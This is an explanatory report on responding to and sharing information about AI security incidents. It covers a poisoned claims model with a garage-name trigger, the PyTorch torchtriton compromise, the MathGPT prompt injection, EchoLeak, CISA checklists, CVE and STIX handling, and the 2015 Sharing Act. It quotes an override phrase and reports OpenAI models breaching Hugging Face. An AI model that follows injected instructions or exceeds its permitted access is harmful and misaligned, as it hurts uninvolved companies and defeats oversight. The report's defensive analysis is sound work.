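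The firm rolls back the model to version 14 and its training data to the copy saved on 2 March. It must also withdraw any versions it built for individual insurers from version 15 or 16. When it later adds newer data, it should leave out the supplier's whole batch of 40,000, because the 400 planted claims were easy to find only once somebody knew the garage's name, and others may use a different trigger. The firm also needs to check the supplier's earlier deliveries before trusting version 14, because 3 March is only the earliest known entry date.

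To test the rollback, engineers take 500 old claims that investigators have proved fraudulent and make a copy of each with the garage's name inserted. Version 16 clears 45 of the originals and 460 of the copies. Version 14 clears 48 of the originals and 47 of the copies, so the name no longer makes a noticeable difference. The firm can restart the service with version 14, but that model's training data includes no frauds since February, so insurers may want staff to check large claims. Version 17, trained on the cleaned data, must pass the same test before release. Passing would show that this trigger is gone but would not rule out others.

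### Stolen model files and access keys

A company can revoke a stolen key in minutes, but the thief may have already used it to create accounts or other keys. The company should look for these before announcing that the danger is over.

A developer cannot take back a stolen model file. Thieves can run it on their own machines, remove its safeguards and search privately for inputs that defeat the version still in service. The developer therefore has to assume that attackers will permanently know more about the model. The developer can give the file's fingerprint to sites that host models so they can spot exact copies, but a slightly altered copy will get past that check.

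Some thieves copy a model without stealing its file, by sending it huge numbers of queries and training another model on the answers. OWASP suggests limiting or suspending accounts whose query volume looks abnormal. This is quick and fairly safe, since other customers can keep using the model.

A thief who could read model files may also have been able to change them, so the team should compare every file with a trusted fingerprint before restarting the service. Digital signatures don't prevent theft, but they make this check easier because they show who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The coalition published a paper on signing model files alongside its incident framework, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

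### A compromised library: PyTorch in December 2022

PyTorch is a widely used code library for building and training AI models. Its maintainers publish a test edition every night. In December 2022, the Linux version of this nightly edition depended on a smaller package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. The attacker did not need to break into PyTorch's own systems, because the installation program pip gave PyPI priority. People who installed the nightly edition with pip between 25 and 30 December therefore received the malicious package.

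PyTorch learned of the problem at about 4:40 pm GMT on Friday 30 December. The malicious program collected the computer's name, the username and the environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. It also read up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and copied SSH keys, which give access to other machines. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more and sent the rest out through encrypted DNS queries, the lookups computers use to find internet addresses.

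PyTorch published the malicious file's fingerprint and a one-line command that let users check their machines. It took down the affected nightly packages and replaced torchtriton with pytorch-triton. It also registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack, and asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious version. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* dated the code change that removed torchtriton to 22:49 GMT, about six hours after the discovery.

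The program ran only when a user's code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so installing the package did not by itself cause data loss. A company without records of what its staff had run would still have had to assume its data was stolen and replace every key on the affected machines. The package's creator later denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz (2022), but victims could not check that claim.

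PyTorch told users to uninstall the package immediately and clear pip's cache, where downloaded copies remain. This was good advice for most individuals. A company with an incident team should first save the file, its installation date and the network logs, because uninstalling the package also removes evidence. It should then check every system the stolen keys could open, including those where it stores models.

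This is the closest of the four failures to an ordinary software incident. Responders had exact dates and a single fingerprint to search for, and users of the stable edition were safe. A library that secretly interfered with training would be much harder to handle, because every model trained with it during those five days would be suspect and reinstalling the library would not repair them.

### How the published guides compare

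All three guides tell organisations to prepare before an incident and to learn from each one. They differ widely on the details of AI. Nelson and colleagues organise the work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. They treat the first three as wider risk management that supports the response without being part of it. They explain that detailed instructions now change too often for one fixed publication, so readers have to look elsewhere for what to do with a poisoned model. None of their seven introductory examples of incidents involves an AI model.

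OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI fill much of this gap. OWASP is stronger on compromised libraries and on models that a company uses through another firm's service. The coalition gives more detail on logs and on containment for different kinds of AI system. Both define incidents more broadly than the JCDC playbook does. OWASP includes an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and the coalition lists an agent that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks". One team can handle all such events, but it needs to know which count as security incidents. Kumakaw's Google presentation, *Expect the unexpected*, separates security incidents from "AI incidents", a term it reserves for problems with a model's output and logic.

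The coalition's framework includes six sample procedures that software can run. One deals with stolen cloud credentials, but none covers stolen model files or a compromised library. The procedure for poisoned training data consists only of scanning a dataset and having a person confirm the suspected poisoning. It has no steps for withdrawing the model or warning its users.

For recovery, OWASP calls for a complete audit of the restored model's behaviour, and the coalition calls for "verification criteria". Neither sets a threshold for passing, so engineers still have to decide whether, for example, 50 test runs without a problem are enough.

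Neither OWASP nor the coalition appears to have published a test of its guide in a real incident or a measured exercise, and it is doubtful that anyone has run one. OWASP relied on a panel of experts. The coalition's case studies, which include the Capital One data breach, illustrate attacks but don't measure whether its procedures would have shortened them. Several of the coalition's samples also use a step called "decision", which is not among the eight step types the same document permits. This suggests that nobody ran those samples in software that enforces the format.

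To run a small trial of its own, a company could plant a harmless instruction in a test document, let an agent read it, and time how long staff take to notice, disable the agent and find the document.

### When the adopter cannot inspect the model

Most adopters use a model through a provider's service, so they cannot examine its weights or training data, or switch it off for anyone else. The table shows what each company can do at each step.

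| Step | Developer | Provider | Adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Compares reports of odd behaviour across versions | Watches for unusual queries and key use | Watches answers and actions in its own work |
| Establish scope | Works out which versions share the fault | Finds the customers who used them | Finds the decisions that relied on them |
| Preserve evidence | Saves weights, training data and training logs | Saves request logs and the record of versions in service | Saves prompts, outputs and its own tool logs |
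| Contain | Withdraws the faulty version | Blocks it or returns to an earlier one | Disconnects it and starts the fallback |
| Remove the cause | Repairs or retrains the model | Installs the replacement and secures the hosting | Removes planted documents and changes its keys |
| Restore | Explains what it tested | Reopens the service in phases | Tests the model on its own cases |

The Coalition for Secure AI divides the work between "providers" and "consumers". Providers, who include developers and hosts, look after the model, its safeguards and the machines it runs on. Consumers control prompts, filter what the application does and detect incidents. Leaving detection to consumers is only partly reasonable, because a hospital is well placed to notice a strange drug dose but cannot see that twenty other hospitals received the same one. The provider can see that pattern if it looks across its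 customers. In May 2026 the coalition introduced a separate framework on who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

An adopter does control its own connection to the provider. OWASP advises it to revoke or change the keys for the affected service and suspend requests until it trusts the provider again. It should recheck the answers it received during the suspect period, perhaps with a model from another provider. A second model is a useful check, but not an independent one if both models were trained on the same poisoned public data. The adopter can also run test prompts in isolation and ask the provider for a root-cause report.

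The provider may be slow to answer unless the contract requires a prompt response. Before an incident, an adopter should try to negotiate a fixed model version, notice of any changes and a minimum period for keeping logs. A large bank may get all of these terms, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the standard ones, so its best protection is a fallback that works without the provider.

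Adopters that run an openly available model on their own machines can inspect the files and return to an earlier version at any time. But the developer cannot withdraw a faulty version from them and may not know who they are, so a warning has to reach them through the site that distributed the files or through an industry sharing centre.

Some victims have not adopted the AI system that harms them. In 2026 OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which LawAI describes as an uninvolved third party, before OpenAI had finished testing them internally. Such a victim can block the traffic and save its own logs, but it has no connection to switch off and may have no contractual right to the developer's records.

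## What is reported, and what the government does with it

A breached company that has no contract with the AI developer can still report to CISA, which can warn firms the company has never dealt with. The JCDC playbook gives the sender two checklists, one on how CISA should handle the report and one on the incident itself.

### How the sender wants the report handled

The handling checklist has the sender state:

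- what response it wants
- which TLP label applies
- who may receive the information
- whether CISA may name it as the source

A provider that states what response it wants saves time for itself and for CISA. It might want CISA to look for other victims or to ask whether anyone recognises an address, or it might just be passing on background. In *Thoughts*, his notes on the JCDC exercise, Lucas argued that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve as a whole and that organisers should identify which facts each party lacks. The checklist partly does this, although a sender can only ask for facts it knows it is missing.

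The list of recipients lets the sender control who sees the information more precisely than a TLP label alone would. JCDC's members include direct competitors, and a provider may be willing to show its logs to the FBI but not to a rival. The drawback of anonymity is that recipients would probably take a warning about a model more seriously if they knew it came from the model's developer.

### What CISA asks about the incident

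The incident checklist in CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) has about 60 items in nine groups, from how the sender detected the attack to who might be behind it. Roughly one item in five is specific to AI. The table lists the main ones and what a recipient could do with each.

| AI detail | Use to a recipient |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and task | Check whether it runs the same model for similar work |
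| Architecture and source | Find related models, and the site or company that supplied the file |
| Lifecycle phase | Decide whether to search training systems or the live service |
| Connected agents, copilots and other companies' platforms | Look for the same route into its own systems |
| External systems that the model could reach | Judge how far the damage may have spread |
| The adversarial prompt and the model's response | Try the same attack on its own system |
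| Type of attack on the AI | Look up known countermeasures |

JCDC partners can email the completed checklist or submit it through CISA's web form, which encrypts it. Those who use the form should then email a JCDC representative to say so. If the report includes a working demonstration of a flaw that is not yet widely known, CISA wants that part sent through its separate form for vulnerabilities. A company that catches someone exploiting an unknown flaw may have to use two channels during the same emergency.

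Some of the items fit AI incidents poorly. One is introduced as covering the training dataset but then lists facts about the model, so a sender could easily leave out the data. Others cover the Windows registry, changed file extensions and the recycle bin, which are useful for tracing malware but rarely relevant when the attacker only typed a prompt. No item specifically covers the system prompt, the randomness setting or an agent's record of tool calls, though investigators may need all three to understand what happened.

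The checklist also assumes there is an attacker, and 11 of its items are about the attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers a different case, in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. To recognise such a case, CISA would need to know what the operator had told the agent to do, but the 2025 checklist has no item for that.

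### The MathGPT attack as a completed report

The playbook includes a completed example based on a January 2023 attack on MathGPT, a public website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer maths questions. Language models were bad at arithmetic then, so the site had GPT-3 turn each question into a short Python program, ran the program and displayed the answer. A researcher found that he could make the site run code of his choosing by typing instructions instead of a question.

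MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, records the attack in ATLAS, its public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. The table groups the main facts from that record by the kinds of information CISA requests.

| Information requested | MathGPT |
|---|---|
| Affected application | A website that ran Python code written by a model |
| Model | GPT-3, which the site reached over the internet with an access key |
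| Way in | Text typed into the question box |
| Type of attack | Prompt injection |
| Information exposed | The host computer's environment variables, including the GPT-3 access key |
| Other harm | The researcher froze the site, and could have used up its budget for GPT-3 queries |
| Remedy | The site's team blocked certain prompts and replaced the key |

The playbook's version marks missing information as "Unknown/Not Willing to Share". This spares a company from admitting that it is withholding something, but it combines two situations that CISA should treat differently. If MathGPT's owner had kept no logs, nobody could say how many users the outage affected, and CISA would waste its time by asking again. If the owner had the number but feared bad publicity, a promise of anonymity might have been enough to get it.

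Another defender could learn a lot from the completed entries. A company that runs code written by a model should check whether that code can read the company's access keys, and try prompts like those in the entries on a test copy. It could move the code to an isolated machine with no keys on it, stop any program that runs for more than a few seconds and cap its daily spending on the model. These measures would help even if the next attacker used different words. Blocking certain prompts is the remedy least worth copying, because an attacker can rephrase them.

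The report would be much less useful for automatic blocking, because it contains no malicious file and the researcher's IP address would not help anyone stop the next person who tried the same attack. MathGPT is also an easy case to report, because it involved one model, one small application and an attacker who told the owners what he had done. A company reporting an attack on an agent that had used several tools over a weekend would have far more to explain.

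### What CISA does with a report

CISA processes reports in three stages. Suppose that MathGPT's owner had sent one.

In the first stage, CISA aggregates and validates the information. Its analysts would compare the report with others and check whether the facts are correct. OpenAI, for example, could confirm whether somebody had used the stolen key. Several weak reports can be convincing together if their senders did not know about each other.

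In the second stage, analysis and enrichment, analysts might link the prompts to a known technique, find other applications built in the same way, and add advice on isolating the code. CISA also removes victims' identities before passing the information on.

Anonymising a report of an AI incident takes more than deleting the company's name. Anyone could work out who ran "a maths website that executes code written by GPT-3". If only one hospital group uses a particular diagnostic model, the model's name identifies the group. Removing the model's name would protect the group, but the report's recipients would lose the detail they most need to check their own systems. The sender and CISA would have to settle this case by case, perhaps by giving the name only to the model's developer.

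In the third stage, CISA chooses a defensive action. It can notify victims, share ways of detecting the attack, publish a warning or work with companies to disrupt the attacker's servers. The TLP label limits who CISA can share the reported information with. Putting one strict label on the whole report slows this stage down, because CISA would have to ask the sender before releasing even the attacker's address.

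The playbook provides for *enhanced coordination* in unusual events that need closer joint work. CISA and several partners may then take different actions at the same time. The playbook's example describes the steps of an attack but not who called whom, so a reader cannot learn how CISA would bring in a model's developer, who would decide that the event was unusual enough, or what happens if two partners want different things. A log of the calls from one of the 2024 exercises, with times and job titles, would have been a better example.

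### How long it takes

CISA promises no response times in the playbook. Sam Kinch wrote in CyberScoop's *CISA's AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration* that reports from companies and local governments had often taken weeks or months to get from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, to key federal partners. Kinch, who now works for the security firm Tanium, is a former official at DHS and Cyber Command, which makes his claim credible. But he was describing cyber reports in general, and he gives no figures or cases, so it is unclear how often such delays occur.

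The DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) is more favourable about speed. Auditors examined 34 unclassified items that CISA had shared in 2023 and 2024 and found that it had shared them in good time. However, those items went through an automated system that forwards them as they arrive, whereas a person has to read an emailed account of strange model behaviour.

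Slow warnings are becoming less useful. In November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents to break into more organisations, and to do so faster, though they still relied on familiar techniques and flaws (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The next day, the FBI's director promoted a programme meant partly to streamline reporting. Even a rough target for CISA's response, such as a first human reply within four hours, would help a company decide whether to wait or start calling other victims itself.

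### Why a prompt is harder to block than an address

An ordinary indicator of compromise is an exact value that software can search for. In the PyTorch case, anyone could search for the malicious file's fingerprint. A firewall that receives a malicious address can block it for thousands of machines before anyone has read the report.

Exact matching rarely works for prompts, because a reworded instruction no longer matches the original. Blocking any text that contains "ignore your instructions" would also block harmless text that quotes the phrase. A prompt that works on one model may fail on the next version, or on the same model with a different system prompt, so a recipient that tries the prompt without success can't conclude that its systems are safe.

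A change in behaviour is even harder to describe as an indicator. "The model approves too many claims from one garage" would be a valuable warning to an insurer, but no firewall can act on it. The insurer would have to write a test and run it many times.

Recipients can still use a prompt if the sender explains what the model was connected to, what the attacker wanted it to do and how often the attack succeeded. They could then create variations of the prompt for their regular tests or to train a filter. The playbook's checklist covers much of this context but has no specific item for the success rate.

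Sharing malicious prompts also carries a risk that sharing addresses doesn't. If an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise a batch of incident reports, the assistant will read any malicious prompts in them and may follow one. Security teams commonly exchange malware samples in locked files so that nobody runs them by accident. Malicious prompts that work deserve similar care, with a clear warning and a separate file that office software does not index.

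All this is slower because senders put the AI details into free-text boxes or the body of an email. One company may write "GPT-4o", another "OpenAI's model" and a third the name of the product it bought. An analyst would probably realize that these could refer to the same model, but a program that counts reports by model might count them separately, and the first sign of a shared fault could go unnoticed.

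### Formats that software can read

Since 2016, CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a system for exchanging indicators without human involvement. AIS uses a standard format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) for the indicators and a companion standard, TAXII, to send them. A STIX indicator contains a pattern such as `[ipv4-addr:value = '198.51.100.7']`, which a security program can turn directly into a search or a blocking rule.

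The volume of AIS is large but very uneven, as these figures from DHS OIG show.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participating organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The number of items shared collapsed in 2022 after one federal agency that had supplied about nine million items left. It recovered in 2024 mainly because of one security company, which supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The company supplied roughly 4.4 million items to each collection, so the 2024 total probably counts many of the same items twice.

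Volume is a poor measure of usefulness. Participants told CISA that they struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their own industry, and CISA now scores each item to help them filter out false alarms. DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all of them private organisations, and those it interviewed found AIS useful. The organisations that replied may well be the ones that liked it most, so this is weak evidence for a service that costs about $1 million a month. The volume totals also don't separate threats to AI systems from other threats.

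STIX would need additions to carry a full AI report. Version 2.1 has predefined objects for files, addresses, software and attackers, but none for an AI model or a prompt. A sender can put the prompt in a note or define a new object, but a recipient's software may ignore an object it does not recognise. CISA officials told the inspector general that many commercial security products still didn't consistently support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, even for ordinary indicators. If AI objects were added to the standard, vendors would therefore still need to support them in their products.

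MITRE has done the most to adapt the format to AI. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where trusted contributors can report AI incidents and receive anonymised data about incidents reported by others. MITRE based the incident format on STIX 2.1 and also published its ATLAS catalogue in STIX, so software can connect an incident to a known technique and its countermeasures. According to MITRE (2024), more than 15 companies worked with it on the scheme, which covers accidents as well as attacks. The scheme can therefore accept some events that the JCDC playbook does not cover.

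It is unclear how many companies use the website to report incidents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say that the wider project has added more than 20 case studies and 45 techniques to ATLAS, which now publishes updates monthly. The project has also produced a first "rapid response" report on emerging AI incidents. They don't say how many incidents members shared privately or how quickly submissions reached other members. The number of case studies can't be used to estimate either, because ATLAS also includes realistic tests by security researchers.

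The ATLAS catalogue is probably the more useful part for a company writing to CISA. The playbook's checklist invites senders to cite ATLAS techniques, and a technique's name stays the same when an attacker rewords a prompt. Analysts can therefore use the names to reliably group reports about the same kind of attack, though the catalogue doesn't block attacks by itself.

### AI flaws in the CVE catalogue

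The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number. A security team can use that number to look up the affected versions, search its machines for them and install the fix. CISA requests the CVE number, if there is one, in its incident checklist. MITRE runs the catalogue with CISA's backing, but software makers assign many of the numbers and decide whether a problem in their own product qualifies.

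The system works well when the flaw is in the software around a model. One record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion from GitLab, a software development platform. The record lists the affected versions, so customers know when to upgrade. Another record, in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, describes a flaw from August 2026 in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let a crafted prompt bypass the step at which a person must approve an agent's code. Installing version 0.8.5 fixes the flaw.

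Both flaws belong to a catalogued type of weakness in which a model fails to distinguish a user's input from its developer's instructions. A company can use this category to search for related flaws even though the prompts that exploit them have nothing in common.

Whether a model itself should get a CVE number is more contentious. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that in most cases it should not, because any model can reveal some of its training data or obey a misleading prompt, and giving one model a number doesn't identify anything users can fix. NVIDIA compares this to a database that correctly answers a malicious query passed on by a careless application. The fault there is in the application, and its maker should repair it.

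NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model with poisoned training data, because the faulty weights are then a specific product that users can identify and replace. This limit is sensible for a catalogue of repairs, although NVIDIA publishes models and would benefit from fewer entries about them. But it leaves adopters without a common reference for a weakness that is unusually severe in one model, such as when a known attack prompt works far more often on a popular model than on its rivals. Adopters might not be able to patch that model, but they could choose another.

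In October 2025, the CVE programme's board discussed a draft guide on when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers. The working group behind the draft emphasised that most problems arise in applications (CVE Board, 2025), which agrees with NVIDIA's main point. Earlier that year, working groups were planning a tag for AI-related records (CVE Program, 2025). The tag would take little effort to add and would let a hospital, for example, get alerts about AI flaws without reading all the other records.

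For now, researchers have to estimate the number of AI flaws in the catalogue. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. About 2,000 (1.57%) were relevant to AI. Two thirds of those were conventional flaws in the software used to build or run AI, and about 670 involved attacks on AI itself. Even a small error rate could distort these figures. If the agents wrongly flagged one in every 200 unrelated records, about 630 of the 2,000 would be false matches.

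The true number of flaws is higher, because many never enter the catalogue. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% gave outsiders no channel for reporting a flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies. A researcher who finds that a model leaks other customers' data may not know whether the company would treat the leak as a security flaw, a feature or a complaint.

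Disagreement about what counts as a flaw can be expensive. Ray, a popular program for spreading AI work across many computers, had a function that accepted jobs without checking who had sent them. People disputed whether this was a vulnerability or an intended feature, so security scans left it out. Colter and colleagues report that attackers exploited it for seven months to steal data and to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. They cite an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked computing, though that figure is hard to check. Ray's users would have been better served if the scans had warned them about the function despite the dispute.

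The catalogue is also growing quickly, with an average of 174 new records a day in the first months of 2026, up from 132 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). A security team can keep up only if software matches new records to the products the team uses. Participants at a forum in July said that inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers often prevented this matching, according to CVE Program (2026).

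AI models make the matching harder. Developers download an open model, fine-tune it and publish the result under a new name, and others then adapt that version. If somebody finds poisoned weights in the original, a hospital using a third-generation copy will not find its product in the record, and the copy's fingerprint will not match the original's. The hospital would have to ask its supplier which model the copy came from, and the supplier may not have kept track.

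## Legal protection for those who share

A company can fill in CISA's checklist but never send it, because its lawyers usually review it first and weigh what the company could lose by reporting. The harm from not reporting falls mostly on others.

### Why a lawyer may advise silence

The firm whose claims-screening model learned to clear any claim that named a certain garage may want to share what it found. Its engineers might send CISA the garage's name, some of the planted examples and a note that faulty versions of the model ran for seven weeks before anyone noticed. They might also want to warn rival firms that buy data from the same supplier.

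The firm's lawyers would see several risks. An insurer that lost money could sue and use the note as evidence of careless testing. An insurance regulator might open an investigation. A journalist could ask CISA for the note under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. If the note draws on an inquiry the lawyers directed, sharing it could waive legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice and related work out of court. The warning to rivals might look like collusion if they all dropped the supplier at once. The planted claims may also contain details of real drivers, whose privacy the firm has promised to protect.

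A firm that has already withdrawn a faulty model gains little from reporting the fault, so even a small legal risk can deter it.

### What the 2015 Sharing Act protects

Congress passed the 2015 Sharing Act to reduce these risks. (Law firms often call it "CISA 2015", although it is not the law that created the agency.) It protects two kinds of information. A *cyber threat indicator* is information necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

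- malicious reconnaissance, such as odd traffic that seems meant to gather technical details
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability, or unusual activity that points to one
- a method of getting a legitimate user to enable an attack unwittingly
- malicious command and control, meaning the remote direction of hijacked machines
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of what the attacker stole
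- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure

The U.S. Code (2020) defines a *defensive measure* as "an action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" applied to a system or its data to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into someone else's system without consent, so a company cannot claim protection for a tool that hacks back.

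The table sets the lawyers' concerns beside the protection that the Act gives to these two kinds of information.

| Concern | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss suits against a company for sharing or receiving the information properly | Suits over the breach or the faulty model |
| Regulators | Governments may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | Evidence that a regulator obtains elsewhere; agencies may also draw on the information when writing cybersecurity rules |
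| Public records | Federal and state authorities must withhold the information | Anything the company publishes itself |
| Legal privilege | Giving the information to the federal government does not waive privilege | Privileged material that the company gives to other firms |
| Competition law | Companies may exchange the information and help one another against threats | Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts |
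| Customer privacy | Companies may share the information despite other laws | Personal details that the company should have removed |

The last protection is unusually broad. The official text on GovInfo permits sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", as long as the company has a cybersecurity purpose and follows the rules on classified information. Passing on a rival's weakness to win the rival's customers is not a cybersecurity purpose.

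Before sharing, the company must check the material for personal information not directly related to the threat and remove any that it knows identifies a specific person. It may use software to do this. The claims firm would delete the drivers' names but keep the garage's name, because it is the trigger. Privacy was a main worry when Congress debated the law, but recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025).

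A company that shares with the federal government is immune from lawsuits only if it uses the process run by DHS, which accepts email, a web form and automated feeds. There are exceptions for follow-up conversations about information already sent and for a regulated company's talks with its own regulator. A company that phones an FBI agent first may have weaker protection for that call, so emailing CISA before phoning is safer.

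The U.S. Code also requires a company that receives an indicator to respect any lawful restriction the sender has placed on it. This may give a TLP label some legal force it lacks by itself, though a court might find that a colour alone doesn't state the restriction clearly enough.

The Act also protects companies that monitor systems for attacks. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) notes that industry values this protection because such monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. The protection probably covers an AI provider that scans prompts for attacks on its own service, but not one that reads conversations for another reason, such as checking whether users are lonely.

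### Eight kinds of AI information

The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not specifically address AI. Its definitions are broad enough to cover much of what an AI company might report, but they clearly cover only the attacker's address and the package's fingerprint. The other six conclusions in the table are inferred from the definitions, and a court could disagree with them.

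| Information | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's address | Covered | It helps identify the machines behind the attack |
| A malicious package's fingerprint | Covered | It identifies the attacker's code, and security software can use it as a signature |
| An injected prompt | Probably covered (inference) | It shows how to defeat a security control |
| A jailbreak text | Doubtful (inference) | Using it may break only a consumer term of service |
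| Poisoned data samples | Probably covered (inference) | They show how the attacker corrupted the model |
| User conversation logs | Mostly outside (inference) | Most of a log is not necessary to describe a threat |
| A report that a developer's own agent entered another company's system | Doubtful (inference) | The technical facts fit the definition better than the account of what the developer did |
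| A test result showing a dangerous capability | Mostly outside (inference) | A capability is neither an attack nor a flaw in a system |

In the EchoLeak case, a prompt injected through an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak company data. The clause about tricking a legitimate user fits awkwardly because the email fooled the assistant and the employee did nothing. The clause about defeating a security control fits better because the email got past the barriers meant to keep data inside the company.

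A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service or licences. A teenager who gets a chatbot to write insults has broken the provider's terms but has not endangered a computer system. If the same prompt makes a shop's chatbot reveal other customers' orders, the provider can share it with much more confidence that the Act applies.

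A jailbreak that produces working malware is harder to classify. Once somebody uses the malware, the jailbreak is arguably an attribute of that threat. But a provider would want to warn other developers earlier, while an attack is still only a possibility. The exclusion refers to *consumer* terms, so it might not apply to a business customer that breaks its contract in the same way.

The claims firm has 400 poisoned samples in a batch of 40,000 claims. It could probably share the 400, with the drivers' details removed, because another firm could compare them with its own data. The remaining claims would help only if the firm suspected a second trigger, and then it should explain why.

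Suppose a provider finds that a user spent a week using its model to break into companies. The messages describing the method are probably indicators, and the provider might include the account name if it is directly related to the threat. Any questions the user asked about a medical problem are not indicators, and ordinary privacy law would still apply to them. The provider should therefore share extracts from the conversation logs, not the full logs, even though selecting them takes time during an emergency.

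The Act can apply when the intruder is a developer's own AI agent, as when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in 2026, because a cybersecurity threat needs no human attacker or malicious motive. The agent's route and the flaws it used are probably indicators. The victim can still sue over the intrusion, because the Act shields companies for monitoring systems, defending them or sharing information, but not for breaking into another company's system. The limit on regulators applies to a company's *lawful* activities, which might not include an unauthorised entry.

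The developer's instructions to the agent, and the developer's reasons for not stopping it sooner, are the hardest facts to describe as necessary for identifying the threat. CISA would need them to understand what happened, but they are also the facts the developer's lawyers have most reason to withhold. Reuters reported that AI firms often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Legal caution may explain some of the delay, but firms may also have been slow to notice the breakouts.

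**Dangerous capabilities.** A developer's test result showing that an unreleased model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish does not describe an attack or a vulnerability in anyone's system. If the model finds a specific flaw in a water utility's software during the test, the Act covers information about that flaw. A result showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is almost certainly outside the Act, because no computer system is at risk.

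### A law that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it lapsed at the end of 30 September 2025. After a six-week gap, the president signed a spending law on 12 November that extended the Act to 30 January 2026. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing the Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction* (2025) lists the spending law as Public Law 119-37.

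The Act then expired again for four days. On 3 February another spending law extended it to 30 September, as Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) reports. That law made no other substantive changes to the Act, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The law firm Wiley, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, called the extension "a brief reprieve" and wrote that a long-term renewal would take more work from Congress, the administration and industry.

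The latest extension, section 2011 of H.R. 6500, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026, the day the government's temporary funding also expires. The president signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Information that a company shares before the Act expires keeps its protection afterwards.

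During the first lapse, companies weren't sure what they could safely do even within their own industry groups. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) says the November renewal settled doubts about taking part in ISACs. DHS's automated sharing system could keep running without the Act, because DHS had begun building it under other powers.

It is much less clear whether companies shared less during the six-week gap. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that industry groups predicted a drop in sharing and federal officials predicted disruption. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might become less willing to share, and that the exchange of threat information and even the market for security services "may collapse". Neither source gives a figure for sharing in that period.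 No such collapse followed, though companies that expected Congress to renew the law soon may have kept sharing as before.

Counts from the automated system would be a poor test. One security company supplied most of the items in 2024, so a fall in the total might reflect only a decision by that company's lawyers. A better test would compare how many companies sent reports each week, and how long they took, before, during and after the gap.

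### Renewing the Act for ten years

Geller's *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026) reported that three dozen business groups were pressing Congress to renew the Act for another ten years. The strongest argument for a clean renewal, which would change only the expiry date, is that companies need to plan. A bank cannot easily negotiate a sharing agreement with its AI provider if the legal protection might expire in ten weeks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) similarly says that the short renewals and occasional lapses leave companies unsure whether they can rely on the Act. Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026) quotes Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State calling short renewals "counterproductive".

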